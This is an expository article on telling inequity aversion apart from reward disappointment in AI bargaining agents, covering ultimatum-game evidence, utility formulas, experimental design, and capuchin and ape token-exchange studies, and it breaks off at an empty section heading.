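# Distinguishing inequity aversion from reward disappointment in AI agents' bargaining behaviour

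## What are inequity aversion and reward disappointment?

Inequity aversion and reward disappointment are two explanations for why a bargainer might reject an offer that would leave it better off than no deal. Inequity aversion means choosing as if getting less than another party were bad in itself. Reward disappointment means reacting to an outcome because it is worse than expected, whatever others receive. Economists and psychologists developed both ideas in studies of people and animals, and the question of which one explains a rejection now also comes up for AI agents that bargain. For these agents, both terms describe patterns of choice and imply nothing about feelings.

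Suppose an AI agent is negotiating for its user over how to split 100 dollars with a counterpart. The counterpart offers the agent 30 dollars and would keep 70. The agent knows both figures. Its instructions mention that this counterpart usually offers half, so it also had reason to expect 50. The agent refuses, the deal falls through, and the user loses the 30 dollars.

Inequity aversion can explain the refusal, since accepting would have left the agent 40 dollars behind the counterpart and refusing left both with nothing. Reward disappointment can explain it equally well, since the offer of 30 dollars was 20 below the forecast. Testing lower offers would not help much to separate the two explanations, because both predict more refusals as offers fall. Each dollar the counterpart takes off its offer adds one dollar to the shortfall against the forecast and two dollars to the gap between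 the parties.

### The ultimatum game

In a single round of the ultimatum game, which experimenters have run with people since the early 1980s, a proposer offers a responder a split of a fixed sum. Each gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible.

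In experiments, people play differently. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses, in which the average offer is 41.5% of the sum, the most common offer is an even split, and responders refuse about 16% of offers. Refusals fall steadily as offers rise. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, pooled 875 offers from earlier experiments and found that 71% were between 40 and 50% of the sum and under 4% were below 20%. Proposers have good reason to avoid very low offers, since responders turn down offers of around 10 to 20% more than half the time, according to *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (Vavra, Chang and Sanfey, 2018). Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), who combined 75 results from 37 papers, found fewer refusals when more money was at stake, but Fehr and Schmidt report the same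 broad regularities even in an Indonesian experiment with a sum worth three months of the participants' income.

People disagree about whether to accept an offer of 30 out of 100. The average responder's minimum is 27.1%, by Schank and Miller's figures, so a person in the agent's position might well accept or reject it.

Fehr and Schmidt explain human refusals by inequity aversion, which became the standard account. Vavra and colleagues favour a rival account, in which responders react to the difference between the offer and the offer they expected. The ordinary game distinguishes poorly between the two because responders typically expect a nearly equal split, so an offer far below equality is also far below what they expected. Before the first round, Vavra and colleagues asked their participants what proposers would offer out of 20 euros, and the average answer was 8.50, or 42.5%.

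### What it means for an AI agent to refuse

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when other software acts on what it writes. Such an agent can refuse an offer by writing that it refuses or by naming a minimum that the offer does not reach. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used the second method in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asking six models for the lowest share of a sum that the responder should accept.

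A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers define. It refuses an offer by selecting the "reject" action, normally because its training has led it to estimate a higher value for rejecting than for accepting.

Many reinforcement-learning agents store their expectation as an explicit estimate of future reward, which an experimenter can read directly. A reward below the estimate makes the agent revise the estimate but does not by itself make refusing worthwhile, so being a learning agent does not guarantee reward disappointment. A language model does not display such an estimate, so an experimenter has to ask for its forecast, or put one into its instructions and check that its answers reflect it.

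Araujo and Uhlig varied the size of the sum to be divided and whether each party was a human or an AI. They called behaviour that resembles people's, including the refusal of low offers, "Human Mode (Inequality Aversion)". Their description of the behaviour is sound, but "Inequality Aversion" is an explanation, and the data cannot support it over reward disappointment without a measure of what the models expected.

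### Five things an offer can fall short of

Part of the difficulty is that "too low" always means lower than a reference point, the amount against which the agent judges an outcome. A bargaining agent has at least five possible reference points.

| Reference point | In the example | Term for a refusal that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart's share | The counterpart keeps 70 | Inequity aversion, towards the counterpart |
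| A peer's deal | Another agent got 50 from the same counterpart | Inequity aversion, towards a peer |
| The expected offer | The agent forecast 50 | Reward disappointment |
| A reward received earlier | The agent itself got 50 last time | Contrast effect |
| The best offer the distributor could have made | The counterpart was free to offer 50 or more | Social disappointment |

Fehr and Schmidt define inequity aversion as a willingness to give up some material payoff to move towards a more equitable outcome. A player with disadvantageous inequity aversion loses utility from getting less than another party, and a player with advantageous inequity aversion loses utility from getting more. Fehr and Schmidt's formula for the responder's utility subtracts a penalty for each, and they assume that the disadvantageous penalty has at least as much weight. Used without an adjective, the term means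 the disadvantageous kind. The definition doesn't specify who the other party is. For laboratory games, where strangers take their roles at random, Fehr and Schmidt assume that players compare themselves with the others in the game and take the equal split as the equitable outcome. They say that the right comparison outside the laboratory is an empirical question.

An agent may instead compare its deal with that of a peer, a third party in the same position. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) point out in *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining* that job applicants compare a salary with what similar employees earn, and rarely with the profit the employer will make from hiring them. In *A Theory of Peer-induced Fairness in Games*, Ho and Su (2008) model this with one proposer who bargains with two responders in turn, where the second responder gets a rough signal of what the first received.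 The model predicts that the same offer becomes less acceptable to the second responder as the signal rises. In the published version, *Peer-Induced Fairness in Games* (2009), they estimate that the comparison with the other responder weighs twice as much as the comparison with the proposer.

Reward disappointment doesn't require another party. If the agent forecast 50 and gets 30, the shortfall is the same whether the remaining 70 goes to a counterpart, to a charity or to nobody. A closely related phenomenon is the contrast effect, in which an agent values a reward less because it recently saw or had a better one. Psychologists who study animals often treat this as a kind of expectation, reasoning that past rewards create a forecast of future ones. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) describes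 it this way under the name "frustration hypothesis". But a contrast effect can occur without disappointment. An agent that got 50 yesterday and reliably knows it will get 30 today makes no forecasting error when the 30 arrives, yet it might value the 30 less than an agent that never saw the 50.

Social disappointment is a reaction to how the distributor, the person, agent or machine that hands out rewards, treats the recipient. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* to explain why chimpanzees refuse poor food from a human experimenter. On their account, the chimpanzee reacts to being treated worse than the experimenter could have treated it, regardless of what a neighbouring chimpanzee gets. They describe an emotion, but only the pattern of choice carries over to an AI agent.

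Human responders also react to what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders refused identical ultimatum offers at different rates depending on which other offers were available to the proposer. *Reciprocity models revisited*, a 2024 study, reports the same for a split of 8 to 2. Both parties' payoffs are the same in each case, so a theory based only on final payoffs can't explain the difference.

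These reference points are hard to separate even in theory, because one piece of information often sets several of them. In the opening example, the agent's instructions say that the counterpart usually offers half. The agent bases its forecast of 50 on that sentence, and also learns from it what its peers have been getting. Published evidence has the same problem. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study of roughly 10,000 British people as a sign that relative pay matters. The study found that, for a given income, people were less satisfied with their jobs when their "comparison income" was higher. It calculated comparison income by using an earnings equation to predict the wage of someone with the same characteristics. That wage is both what similar people earn and what the person could reasonably have expected to earn, so the result fits inequity aversion and reward disappointment about equally well.

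### Counterparts and peers

Most evidence about AI agents comes from the ultimatum game, while most evidence about animals comes from a task in which two animals do the same work for the same experimenter and one gets better food. In the best-known case, described in the 2024 meta-analysis *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, a capuchin monkey trades a token for cucumber while its neighbour gets a grape. The two tasks involve different comparisons, though people often speak of them as tests of the same thing. In the ultimatum game, the comparison is with the counterpart, who makes the offer and keeps the rest. In the animal task, it is with a peer, and the experimenter who hands out the food keeps nothing.

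Refusing also has different effects in the two cases. In the ultimatum game, it removes the gap by reducing both the counterpart's 70 and the agent's 30 to zero, so an inequity-averse agent has a reason to refuse. A monkey that hands back its cucumber widens the gap, because it ends up with nothing while its neighbour still eats the grape.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser told some human responders the average offer from all proposers before revealing each responder's own offer. They reasoned that if responders simply disliked earning less than other responders, this information should never lead anyone to refuse a positive offer, because refusing only puts the responder further behind. But refusals of a given offer rose by more than 10%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that responders treat the average as a norm for what people in similar circumstances ought to get, and give up money to resist departures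 from it. That may be right, but the average is also the best available forecast of a responder's own offer, and their design does not rule out that responders refused because the average had raised their expectations.

Experimenters can also remove the levelling effect from the ultimatum game by using an impunity design, in which refusing an offer lowers the refuser's payoff but leaves everyone else's unchanged. Participants in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and 6.5% in the impunity version, which suggests that people refuse largely because of how it affects the proposer.

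### Why the answer matters

AI agents have begun to bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, announced in April 2026, Claude models bought, sold and negotiated for the company's employees in an office marketplace for a week. Each of the 69 participants had $100, and ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI-agent marketplace* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed them on topics including their target prices. A target price is a reference point. Anyone who can change an agent's reference point can change which deals it accepts, but which reference point is worth changing depends on why the agent refuses offers.

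An inequity-averse agent changes its behaviour when it learns what others are getting, so a counterpart gains by hiding its own share and its deals with other customers. Human proposers readily do this. In one of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's treatments, proposers knew that the sum was 30 dollars, while responders knew only that it was equally likely to be 10 or 30. In that treatment, 41% of offers were exactly 5 dollars, which looks like an even split of the smaller sum. When responders knew the true amount, only 10% of offers were 5 dollars. An agent that knows the size of the sum, or the prices that other buyers paid, is harder to short-change. Ho and Su argue that buyers who compare prices can limit a seller's freedom to charge different customers different amounts.

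A disappointed agent changes its behaviour when its forecast of the offer changes. Its counterpart can therefore lower its demands by making a run of poor offers, or by arranging for it to read that 25 is normal in this market, before offering 30. Vavra and colleagues found the equivalent in humans, where participants who expected low offers were more likely to accept the offers they got. The agent would lower its demands even if it could see that the counterpart was keeping 70. Telling it how much the counterpart stands to make would protect it only to the extent that this raised its forecast. Its developers would need to control where its forecasts come from, and in particular how far the counterpart can influence them.

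## When do the two explanations predict different choices?

Economists and psychologists have turned both explanations into formulas for what accepting an offer is worth. The formulas make different predictions only when the offer the agent expects varies independently of the split it is offered. Neither formula predicts refusals without an assumption about what refusing is worth.

### A formula for inequity aversion

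In Fehr and Schmidt's model with two players, a player who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The term max(y − x, 0) equals the gap when the player is behind and zero otherwise. So α (alpha) is the utility the player loses for each dollar it is behind, and β (beta) is the utility it loses for each dollar it is ahead. If α is 0.5, getting 3 while the other player gets 7 gives a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) points out that a player with β above 1 would throw away its own money just to shrink its lead.

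Now take an ultimatum game with a pot of 10. An offer x of 5 or less leaves the counterpart with 10 − x, so the gap is 10 − 2x and accepting is worth x − α(10 − 2x). Refusing leaves both with nothing, which means no gap and a utility of 0. The agent therefore accepts any offer above

10α / (1 + 2α)

This acceptance threshold is 0 when α is 0. It approaches 5 as α grows but never reaches it, so the model never predicts that a responder will refuse an equal split. β doesn't appear because a responder with a low offer never gets more than the proposer.

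To match the behaviour in earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. With a pot of 10, their thresholds are 0, 2.5, 3.3 and 4.4. Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 later estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 (95% credible interval 0.302 to 0.642) and an average β of 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). An α of 0.467 gives a threshold of 2.4, or 24% of the pot, which is not far from the average minimum of 27.1% that Schank and Miller report.

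The estimates vary widely around these averages. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and α was larger than β in only about 40% of the cases where a study estimated both. Nunnari and Pozzi put the average α at about 0.83 in games where another player's actions affect the outcome, and at 0.24 in tasks where one person chooses between allocations. They think α estimated from games captures reciprocity as well as a concern for equality. If so, some of what economists record as inequity aversion in the ultimatum game is a response to how the other player behaved.

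### A formula for expectations

Chang and Sanfey (2011), in *Great expectations*, proposed a model in which responders judge an offer against the offer they expected, and found that it outperformed the standard inequity-aversion model. A data page for the study, Chang's *ExpectationViolation* (2016), defines the violation as the mean expected offer minus the actual offer. A simple formula of this kind, which counts only shortfalls, makes accepting x after a forecast of e worth

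x − γ·max(e − x, 0)

and refusing worth 0. Here γ (gamma) is the cost of each dollar by which the offer falls short. If γ is 1 and the forecast is 5, an offer of 3 is worth 3 − 2 = 1. The agent accepts any offer above γe / (1 + γ). The counterpart's share appears nowhere in the formula.

Economists had applied the same idea to choices between gambles long before. In the theories of David Bell (1985) and of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1986), an outcome loses value if it falls short of what the gamble was worth on average. Faruk Gul (1991) instead compares the outcome with the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person would have accepted in place of the gamble. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006) compare the outcome with every outcome the person thought possible, weighted by probability, and give losses more weight than gains.

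The choice of reference point matters when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose an agent thinks that offers of 3 and 7 are equally likely, and then gets 5. Bell's theory implies no disappointment, because 5 is the average. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the 5 is a gain of 2 compared with 3 and a loss of 2 compared with 7, and the loss counts for more. The agent would therefore value the 5 slightly less than if it had been certain of getting 5. Vavra and colleagues found that both the mean and the spread of the offers people expected affected their refusals, so a single number e may not fully describe a forecast.

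A more basic difference between gambles and bargaining is the order of events. Someone choosing a gamble decides before learning the outcome, so the prospect of disappointment is a reason to avoid the gamble. A responder has already seen the disappointing offer when deciding whether to accept it, and the theories about gambles don't imply that giving up the money would remove the disappointment.

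### A pot of 10

Suppose one agent is inequity-averse with an α of 0.5, and another follows the expectation formula with a γ of 1 and a forecast of 5. Accepting an offer x of up to 5 is worth 2x − 5 to both agents, so both have a threshold of 2.5. An offer of 2 is worth −1 to either agent, and an offer of 4 is worth 3. Even if the agents chose with some randomness, and refused worse offers more often, their refusal rates would match. Both should accept any offer above 5, so no series of offers from this pot can tell them apart. The same is true whenever the forecast is half the pot and γ is twice α.

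This is also a problem for the human estimates of α that researchers calculate from refusal thresholds in the ultimatum game. Someone who doesn't care about the other player's share, but expects 5 and has a γ of 1, would be recorded as having an α of 0.5.

The two agents can choose differently when the forecast changes. If it falls to 3, the threshold of the agent that follows the expectation formula drops to 1.5, while the inequity-averse agent's stays at 2.5, so only the first agent would accept an offer of 2. Changing the pot can also produce different choices if the forecast stays the same. With a pot of 20 and a forecast of 5, the inequity-averse agent wants at least 5, while the other agent still accepts anything above 2.5. But if the other agent hears that the pot has doubled and doubles its forecast to 10, both thresholds rise to 5 and the agents' choices no longer distinguish the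 two explanations.

An agent could also have both tendencies. If we subtract both penalties from the offer and call the pot S, the threshold becomes

(αS + γe) / (1 + 2α + γ)

With the same α and γ as before, a pot of 10 and a forecast of 5, the threshold is 3.33. Each extra dollar in the forecast raises it by 33 cents, and each extra dollar in the pot raises it by 17 cents. The ratio of the forecast's effect to the pot's effect equals the ratio of γ to α. An experimenter who varies the pot and the forecast separately can therefore estimate how much each tendency contributes, without having to choose between the two explanations.

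A threshold that moves with the forecast is still not proof of disappointment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations matter in bottom-line setting*, report that expected offers change the minimum that people will accept, but they attribute this to bounded rationality (limits on how well people reason). Expectations may also change what the agent treats as fair. The model in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* compares the offered share with an internal fairness norm instead of a fixed half. If experience can shift that norm, an agent that often sees low offers will start accepting them while remaining averse to inequity as it now defines it. Vavra and colleagues accept that the inequity-aversion model could be rewritten this way, but argue that it would then be a fundamentally different model. In principle, a shifting norm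 can be distinguished from disappointment, because an agent must know the size of the pot to apply a norm about shares, whereas disappointment requires only a forecast in dollars.

### If refusing also disappoints

The expectation formula makes refusing worth 0. That is odd, because an agent that expected 5 and refuses an offer of 2 ends up with nothing, which is even further below its forecast. If the shortfall counts whichever way the agent chooses, then:

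- accepting is worth x − γ(e − x)
- refusing is worth 0 − γe
- accepting is better by x(1 + γ)

A purely disappointed agent never refuses a positive offer. Whatever its forecast, accepting an offer of x is worth x(1 + γ) more than refusing it, which is positive for any positive x. For example, with a forecast of 5 and a γ of 1, accepting 2 is worth −1 and refusing is worth −5.

Any fixed reference point changes how bad each outcome is, but the agent still prefers more money to less, so it ranks its options as a purely self-interested agent would. The same is true of a reinforcement-learning agent that had estimated its reward at 5. Accepting 2 produces an error of −3 and refusing produces an error of −5, so accepting is still the better option.

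A high forecast can lead to refusals in another way, if the agent thinks it will get another chance. An agent that can collect 4 elsewhere should refuse an offer of 3, whether or not it is prone to disappointment. An agent that expects the next counterpart to offer 5 may also refuse 3 to hold out for more. Such an agent would refuse more often as its forecast rose, as the expectation formula predicts, even though it was only maximising its income. A test for disappointment therefore has to make clear to the agent that refusing means getting nothing, with no later rounds.

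### If refusing leaves the gap in place

Inequity aversion explains refusals in the ultimatum game because refusing removes the gap. In an impunity design the counterpart keeps 10 − x whatever the agent does, so for an offer of 5 or less:

- accepting is worth x − α(10 − 2x)
- refusing is worth 0 − α(10 − x)
- accepting is better by x(1 + α)

An agent that cares only about outcomes and dislikes being behind never refuses here either. With an α of 0.5, accepting 2 dollars is worth −1, as in the ultimatum game, but refusing is now worth −4, because the agent loses its 2 dollars and the gap widens from 6 to 8.

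The result is the same when the agent compares itself with a peer. Suppose a peer has p, which is more than the agent's offer x, and keeps it whatever the agent chooses. Accepting is worth x − α(p − x) and refusing is worth −αp, so accepting is again better by x(1 + α). The peer's payoff cancels out, so learning that the peer got 9 instead of 6 shouldn't affect the agent's choice. This is true even in an ultimatum game if the agent compares itself only with the peer, so a dislike of getting less than other responders can't explain why refusals rose when Bohnet and Zeckhauser told people the average offer. It is also true of the token-exchange task with animals, which is an impunity design because the neighbour keeps its grape.

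So neither formula, applied consistently to outcomes, can explain a refusal in an impunity design. People do sometimes refuse in these designs, so something else must make refusal attractive. Such refusals were rare in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, but that paper also cites experiments in which people refused about as often as in the ultimatum game.

### What could make refusing worthwhile

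One candidate is punishment. If the agent values reducing the counterpart's payoff, it has a reason to refuse an offer of 2 dollars in the ultimatum game, because refusing takes 8 dollars from the counterpart. It has no such reason in an impunity design, where nothing it does affects the counterpart.

Protest could explain refusals in both cases. Vavra and colleagues suggest that people who refuse offers in impunity games want to signal that they won't take part in an unfair interaction. The signal can reach the counterpart only if the counterpart finds out about the refusal, so an experimenter can test for protest by keeping refusals secret.

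An agent might also treat accepting a poor deal as bad in itself, even when nobody is watching and refusing changes nothing for anyone else. This is the most natural way to understand the expectation formula, which sets refusal at 0 and so penalises agreeing to less than expected, not ending up with less than expected. That may well describe some bargainers, such as a negotiator who walks away with nothing but can still feel that they didn't settle. But it is an extra assumption about accepting, which disappointment alone doesn't imply.

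The form of the penalty for accepting also matters, because the forecast affects the choice only if that penalty grows with the shortfall. Suppose instead that accepting any offer lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount c, on top of a disappointment penalty that applies to both choices. Accepting an offer x is then better by x(1 + γ) − c, so the agent refuses offers below c / (1 + γ). If c is 2 and γ is 1, it refuses anything below 1, whether it had forecast 3 or 8. An agent could therefore be prone to disappointment and refuse offers without disappointment causing the refusals.

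### From frustration to anger

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, connect disappointment with punishment. In their model, frustration is the difference between the payoff that a player initially expected and the best payoff it can still get. Battigalli (2021) describes this as a fall in expectations that no available action can make good. A frustrated player then chooses as if the counterpart's payoff were a cost. In the simplest version, an action is worth

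own payoff − θ·F·(counterpart's payoff)

where F is the amount of frustration and θ (theta) is the player's sensitivity to it. For AI agents, "frustration" and "anger" are only names for parts of this formula.

Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the model with a small ultimatum game. Ann can make a fair offer, which Bob has to accept and which gives them 2 each. Or she can make a greedy offer, which gives her 3 and him 1 if he accepts, and gives both nothing if he refuses. If Bob was sure the offer would be fair, a greedy offer leaves him with a frustration of 1, since he expected 2 and can now get at most 1. Accepting is worth 1 − 3θ and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses if θ is above 1/3. If he thought the two offers equally likely and planned to accept either, he expected 1.5 and his frustration is only 0.5, so he refuses only if θ is above 2/3. If he was certain that Ann would be greedy,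 he has no frustration and accepts, however large θ is.

The model avoids the earlier difficulty about refusing. Bob's frustration is already fixed when he chooses, and refusing is worth 0 because he and Ann both get nothing.

For a pot of 10, the formula predicts that the agent refuses when θ(e − x)(10 − x) is greater than x. If θ is 2/15, the agent refuses offers below 2.5 when the forecast is 5, and below about 1.6 when the forecast is 3. This threshold shifts almost as much as it does in the expectation formula. But in an impunity design the counterpart gets 10 − x either way, so accepting is better by x and the agent never refuses.

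An agent like this is hard to classify because its refusals are a response to an outcome worse than it expected, but also depend on whether refusing would hurt the counterpart. An experimenter who varied only the forecast would conclude that the agent showed reward disappointment, while one who varied only the effect of refusing on the counterpart might well conclude that it was averse to inequity.

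There is some evidence that people behave this way. Participants in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, yet refused far fewer of them. The paper treats this as evidence that anger isn't the cause of refusals, but it tests a theory in which anger overrides any concern for consequences. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, an angry player has no reason to refuse an offer when refusing costs the counterpart nothing, so the model predicts a low refusal rate. Participants also frowned at unfair offers, but their frowning didn't predict whether they refused, which is harder to reconcile with either account of anger.

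The model's versions differ in whom the player blames. With simple anger, the version described so far, a player may take its frustration out on anyone in the game. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. In a second version, players blame others only for what they did. Blame depends on how much more the other player could have given, and it can't exceed the frustration. This version is close to social disappointment, and it implies that an agent would accept a poor offer set by a lottery, because the counterpart had no choice. Simple anger, inequity aversion and the expectation formula all predict that the source of the offer makes no difference if the payoffs and the forecast are the same.

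In a third version, blame depends on intentions. Suppose Bob was certain Ann would make a fair offer, but she makes a greedy one. He concludes that she had planned to be greedy with a probability of only one in four and expected him to accept. His frustration is 1, but he blames her for only 0.25 of it.

Expectations can also settle into different patterns. If Ann always makes the greedy offer and Bob expects it, he accepts it, and neither has a reason to change. But if Bob's sensitivity θ is at least 1/3, simple anger also allows a stable pattern in which Ann always makes the fair offer because Bob would refuse the greedy one. Bob's response to a greedy offer can therefore differ between the two patterns even though his θ is the same. In a third equilibrium, Ann makes each offer some of the time, and Bob refuses one greedy offer in three whatever his θ. A higher θ there leads to more greedy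 offers, which keep his expectations down. An experimenter who let two AI agents adapt to each other couldn't infer θ from how often one of them refused, so it is safer to fix the offers in advance.

### What an experiment has to vary

The table below gives acceptance thresholds for three agents that behave identically in the ordinary game with a forecast of 5. One has an α of 0.5, one has a γ of 1 and one has a θ of 2/15. The middle column still assumes that refusing is worth 0. A threshold of 0 means the agent accepts any positive offer.

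| Condition | Inequity aversion | Expectation formula | Frustration and anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pot of 10, forecast of 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pot of 10, forecast of 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Pot of 20, forecast of 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Pot of 10, forecast of 5, counterpart keeps its share after a refusal | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pot of 10, forecast of 5, nobody gets the rest | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Only the bigger pot gives all three agents clearly different thresholds, and even that result could be misread. An agent with an α of 0.25 and a γ of 0.5 would also have a threshold of 2.5 in the ordinary game, and its threshold of 3.75 with the bigger pot is close to the 3.4 in the last column. Lowering the forecast distinguishes the inequity-averse agent from the other two, which respond almost identically. Letting the counterpart keep its share distinguishes only the agent that follows the expectation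 formula. An experiment needs to vary the forecast, the counterpart's payoff after an acceptance and its payoff after a refusal one at a time, with the offer held constant.

To cover the other reference points, the experiment also has to vary what a peer gets, what the agent received earlier, and whether the counterpart chose the offer and had better ones available. It must also vary whether anyone learns of a refusal, because the agent may refuse in protest.

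The forecast is the hardest of these to control because almost everything else affects it. A bigger pot, a generous deal for a peer or a counterpart with better offers available gives the agent reason to expect more. If the experimenter changes one of these without also setting the forecast, the forecast will probably change too. The experimenter therefore has to set the forecast in dollars, separately in each condition, and check that the agent holds it before the offer arrives.

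## Which control conditions do animal studies use?

Animal researchers have been trying to separate inequity aversion from disappointment for about two decades. They can't tell a monkey what to expect or ask what it expects, so they vary what it sees and receives and compare how often it refuses. Most of their control conditions are variations on one experiment with capuchin monkeys.

### The token-exchange experiment

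Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published the experiment in 2003. Five female capuchins each sat in a test chamber, usually with a partner on the other side of a mesh. The experimenter handed a monkey a small stone as a token, held out her hand, and gave the monkey food if it returned the stone within 60 seconds. The partner went first and the two then took turns, with 25 exchanges each per session. All the monkeys preferred grapes to cucumber, but they readily worked for cucumber when there was nothing better around. The subject, the monkey whose refusals counted, always exchanged its token for cucumber. There were four conditions:

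- equality, in which the partner also exchanged its token for cucumber
- inequality, in which the partner exchanged its token for a grape
- an effort control, in which the partner got a grape without exchanging anything
- a food control, in which there was no partner and the experimenter put a grape where the partner usually sat

A monkey could refuse either by not returning the token or by not accepting or eating the food, and refusals were split about evenly between the two. In the equality condition, the monkeys failed to return the token less than 5% of the time. *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) gives total refusal rates of 43% for the inequality condition and 49% for the food control. Refusals were most common in the effort control.

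Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins compare their rewards with those of others, and that inequity aversion therefore has early evolutionary roots. They also considered violated expectations, and argued that a subject that had received only cucumber in a session could expect a grape only because it had seen grapes, probably in a partner's hands. But this doesn't rule out reward disappointment, since an animal can be disappointed whatever the source of its expectation.

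Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, compare the task to the impunity game, where a player who dislikes getting less than the other has no reason to refuse. Joseph Henrich raised this problem in 2004, arguing, as Fletcher recounts it, that a monkey that wanted to reduce the inequity should have accepted the cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal replied that their monkeys could not change the division, and that the study was meant to test whether the monkeys would at least recognise it as unequal.

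Animal researchers usually use "inequity aversion" more loosely than Fehr and Schmidt do, to mean that an animal refuses more often because a partner is getting something better. The controls test whether the partner's reward matters at all, not whether the animal would give up some of its own reward to reduce the gap.

### When both animals get the worse food

The basic comparison is the equality condition, which keeps the subject's task, its cucumber and the presence of a partner the same, and changes what the partner receives. In Brosnan and de Waal's 2003 study, there were also no grapes in view when both monkeys were working for cucumber. Clive Wynne pointed out in 2004 that the monkeys might have refused cucumber simply because there was better food around. Oberliessen and Kalenscher cite a later paper for the claim that the grapes were visible in both conditions, but Brosnan and de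 Waal originally wrote that they weren't.

In *Are Apes Inequity Averse?* (2009), Bräuer, Call and Tomasello kept a bucket of each food in front of both apes in every session, so the foods in view were the same across conditions. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, describes the same precaution in dog experiments.

Bräuer and colleagues also varied the order of the conditions. In a 2005 experiment with chimpanzees, Brosnan and others had always run the equality condition first and the food control last. The chimpanzees could have started refusing when grapes first appeared and refused less by the end, which would produce fewer refusals in the food control than in the inequality condition. According to Bräuer and colleagues, the original capuchin study had also confounded condition with order.

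Even with a full bucket of grapes always in view, the two conditions differ in more than the partner's payoff. When both animals get the worse food, the grapes stay in the bucket. When the partner gets a grape, the experimenter picks one up and hands it over, and the subject watches the partner eat it. The subject might refuse more often just because this draws its attention to the grapes.

### When the better food goes to an empty cage

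The 2003 food control deals with part of this problem. The experimenter still moves a grape to the place next door and the subject still exchanges its token for cucumber, but no other monkey gets anything. If the subject refuses because its partner is doing better, it should accept cucumber again in this condition. The monkeys refused about as often as before, 49% of the time compared with 43%. Wynne took this as evidence that they were reacting to the grape rather than to the partner.

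Brosnan and de Waal relied instead on how refusals changed during a session. Between the first 15 exchanges and the last 10, refusals fell in the food control and rose in the inequality condition. They suggested that a monkey gets used to the cucumber when it is alone, but not when it keeps seeing a partner get grapes. The evidence for this is weak. With five animals there are only 32 possible combinations of rises and falls, so even if all five change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The fall in the food control had this minimum p-value, but the rise in the inequality condition had a p-value of 0.18.

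The empty cage also introduces new differences. A partner ate each grape, but in the food control the grapes piled up, so the subject could see as many as 25 by the end of a session. The subject was also alone and no longer saw another monkey trade a token for food. Any of these differences might raise or lower refusals, so similar refusal rates in the two conditions don't prove that the partner was irrelevant. And the experimenter could have given the subject the grapes that went into the empty cage, so social disappointment predicts refusals here as well.

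### The food expectation hypothesis

In *Are apes really inequity averse?*, Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2006) aimed to extend the 2005 chimpanzee experiment with more controls. They tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Two apes sat in separate enclosures about a metre apart and could see each other through a booth. The experimenter gave them food without asking for anything in return.

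In *Are apes really inequity averse?*, apes ignored fewer pieces of the worse food and stayed longer when another ape got something better. Chimpanzees also begged more vigorously. If the apes were averse to inequity, they should have ignored more pieces or left. The paper explains the results by the food expectation hypothesis, which holds that an animal that sees another receive good food comes to expect the same food itself.

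Other researchers have used the same hypothesis to explain why animals refuse. In their version, seeing the partner's grape leads the subject to expect one too, and it refuses the cucumber because it expected something better. So the hypothesis can explain either more refusals or fewer, depending on how the animal responds to its expectation. The apes could eat a piece of carrot and still have a chance of a grape, so hoping for one gave them a good reason to stay. A monkey that has already traded 10 tokens for cucumber might react differently. Without an independent measure of what the animal expects, the hypothesis is hard to test.

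Oberliessen and Kalenscher object that an expectation based on another animal's reward already involves social comparison, so it can't count as a non-social explanation. This seems to confuse learning what to expect from another animal's reward with comparing that reward to one's own. Someone who watches a stranger buy a drink from a vending machine learns what the machine gives for a coin, and may be annoyed to get something worse even if they don't care what the stranger got. A monkey could likewise learn from its partner what a token buys, and its refusal of a worse reward would then be reward disappointment.

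### When the experimenter shows the better food and withholds it

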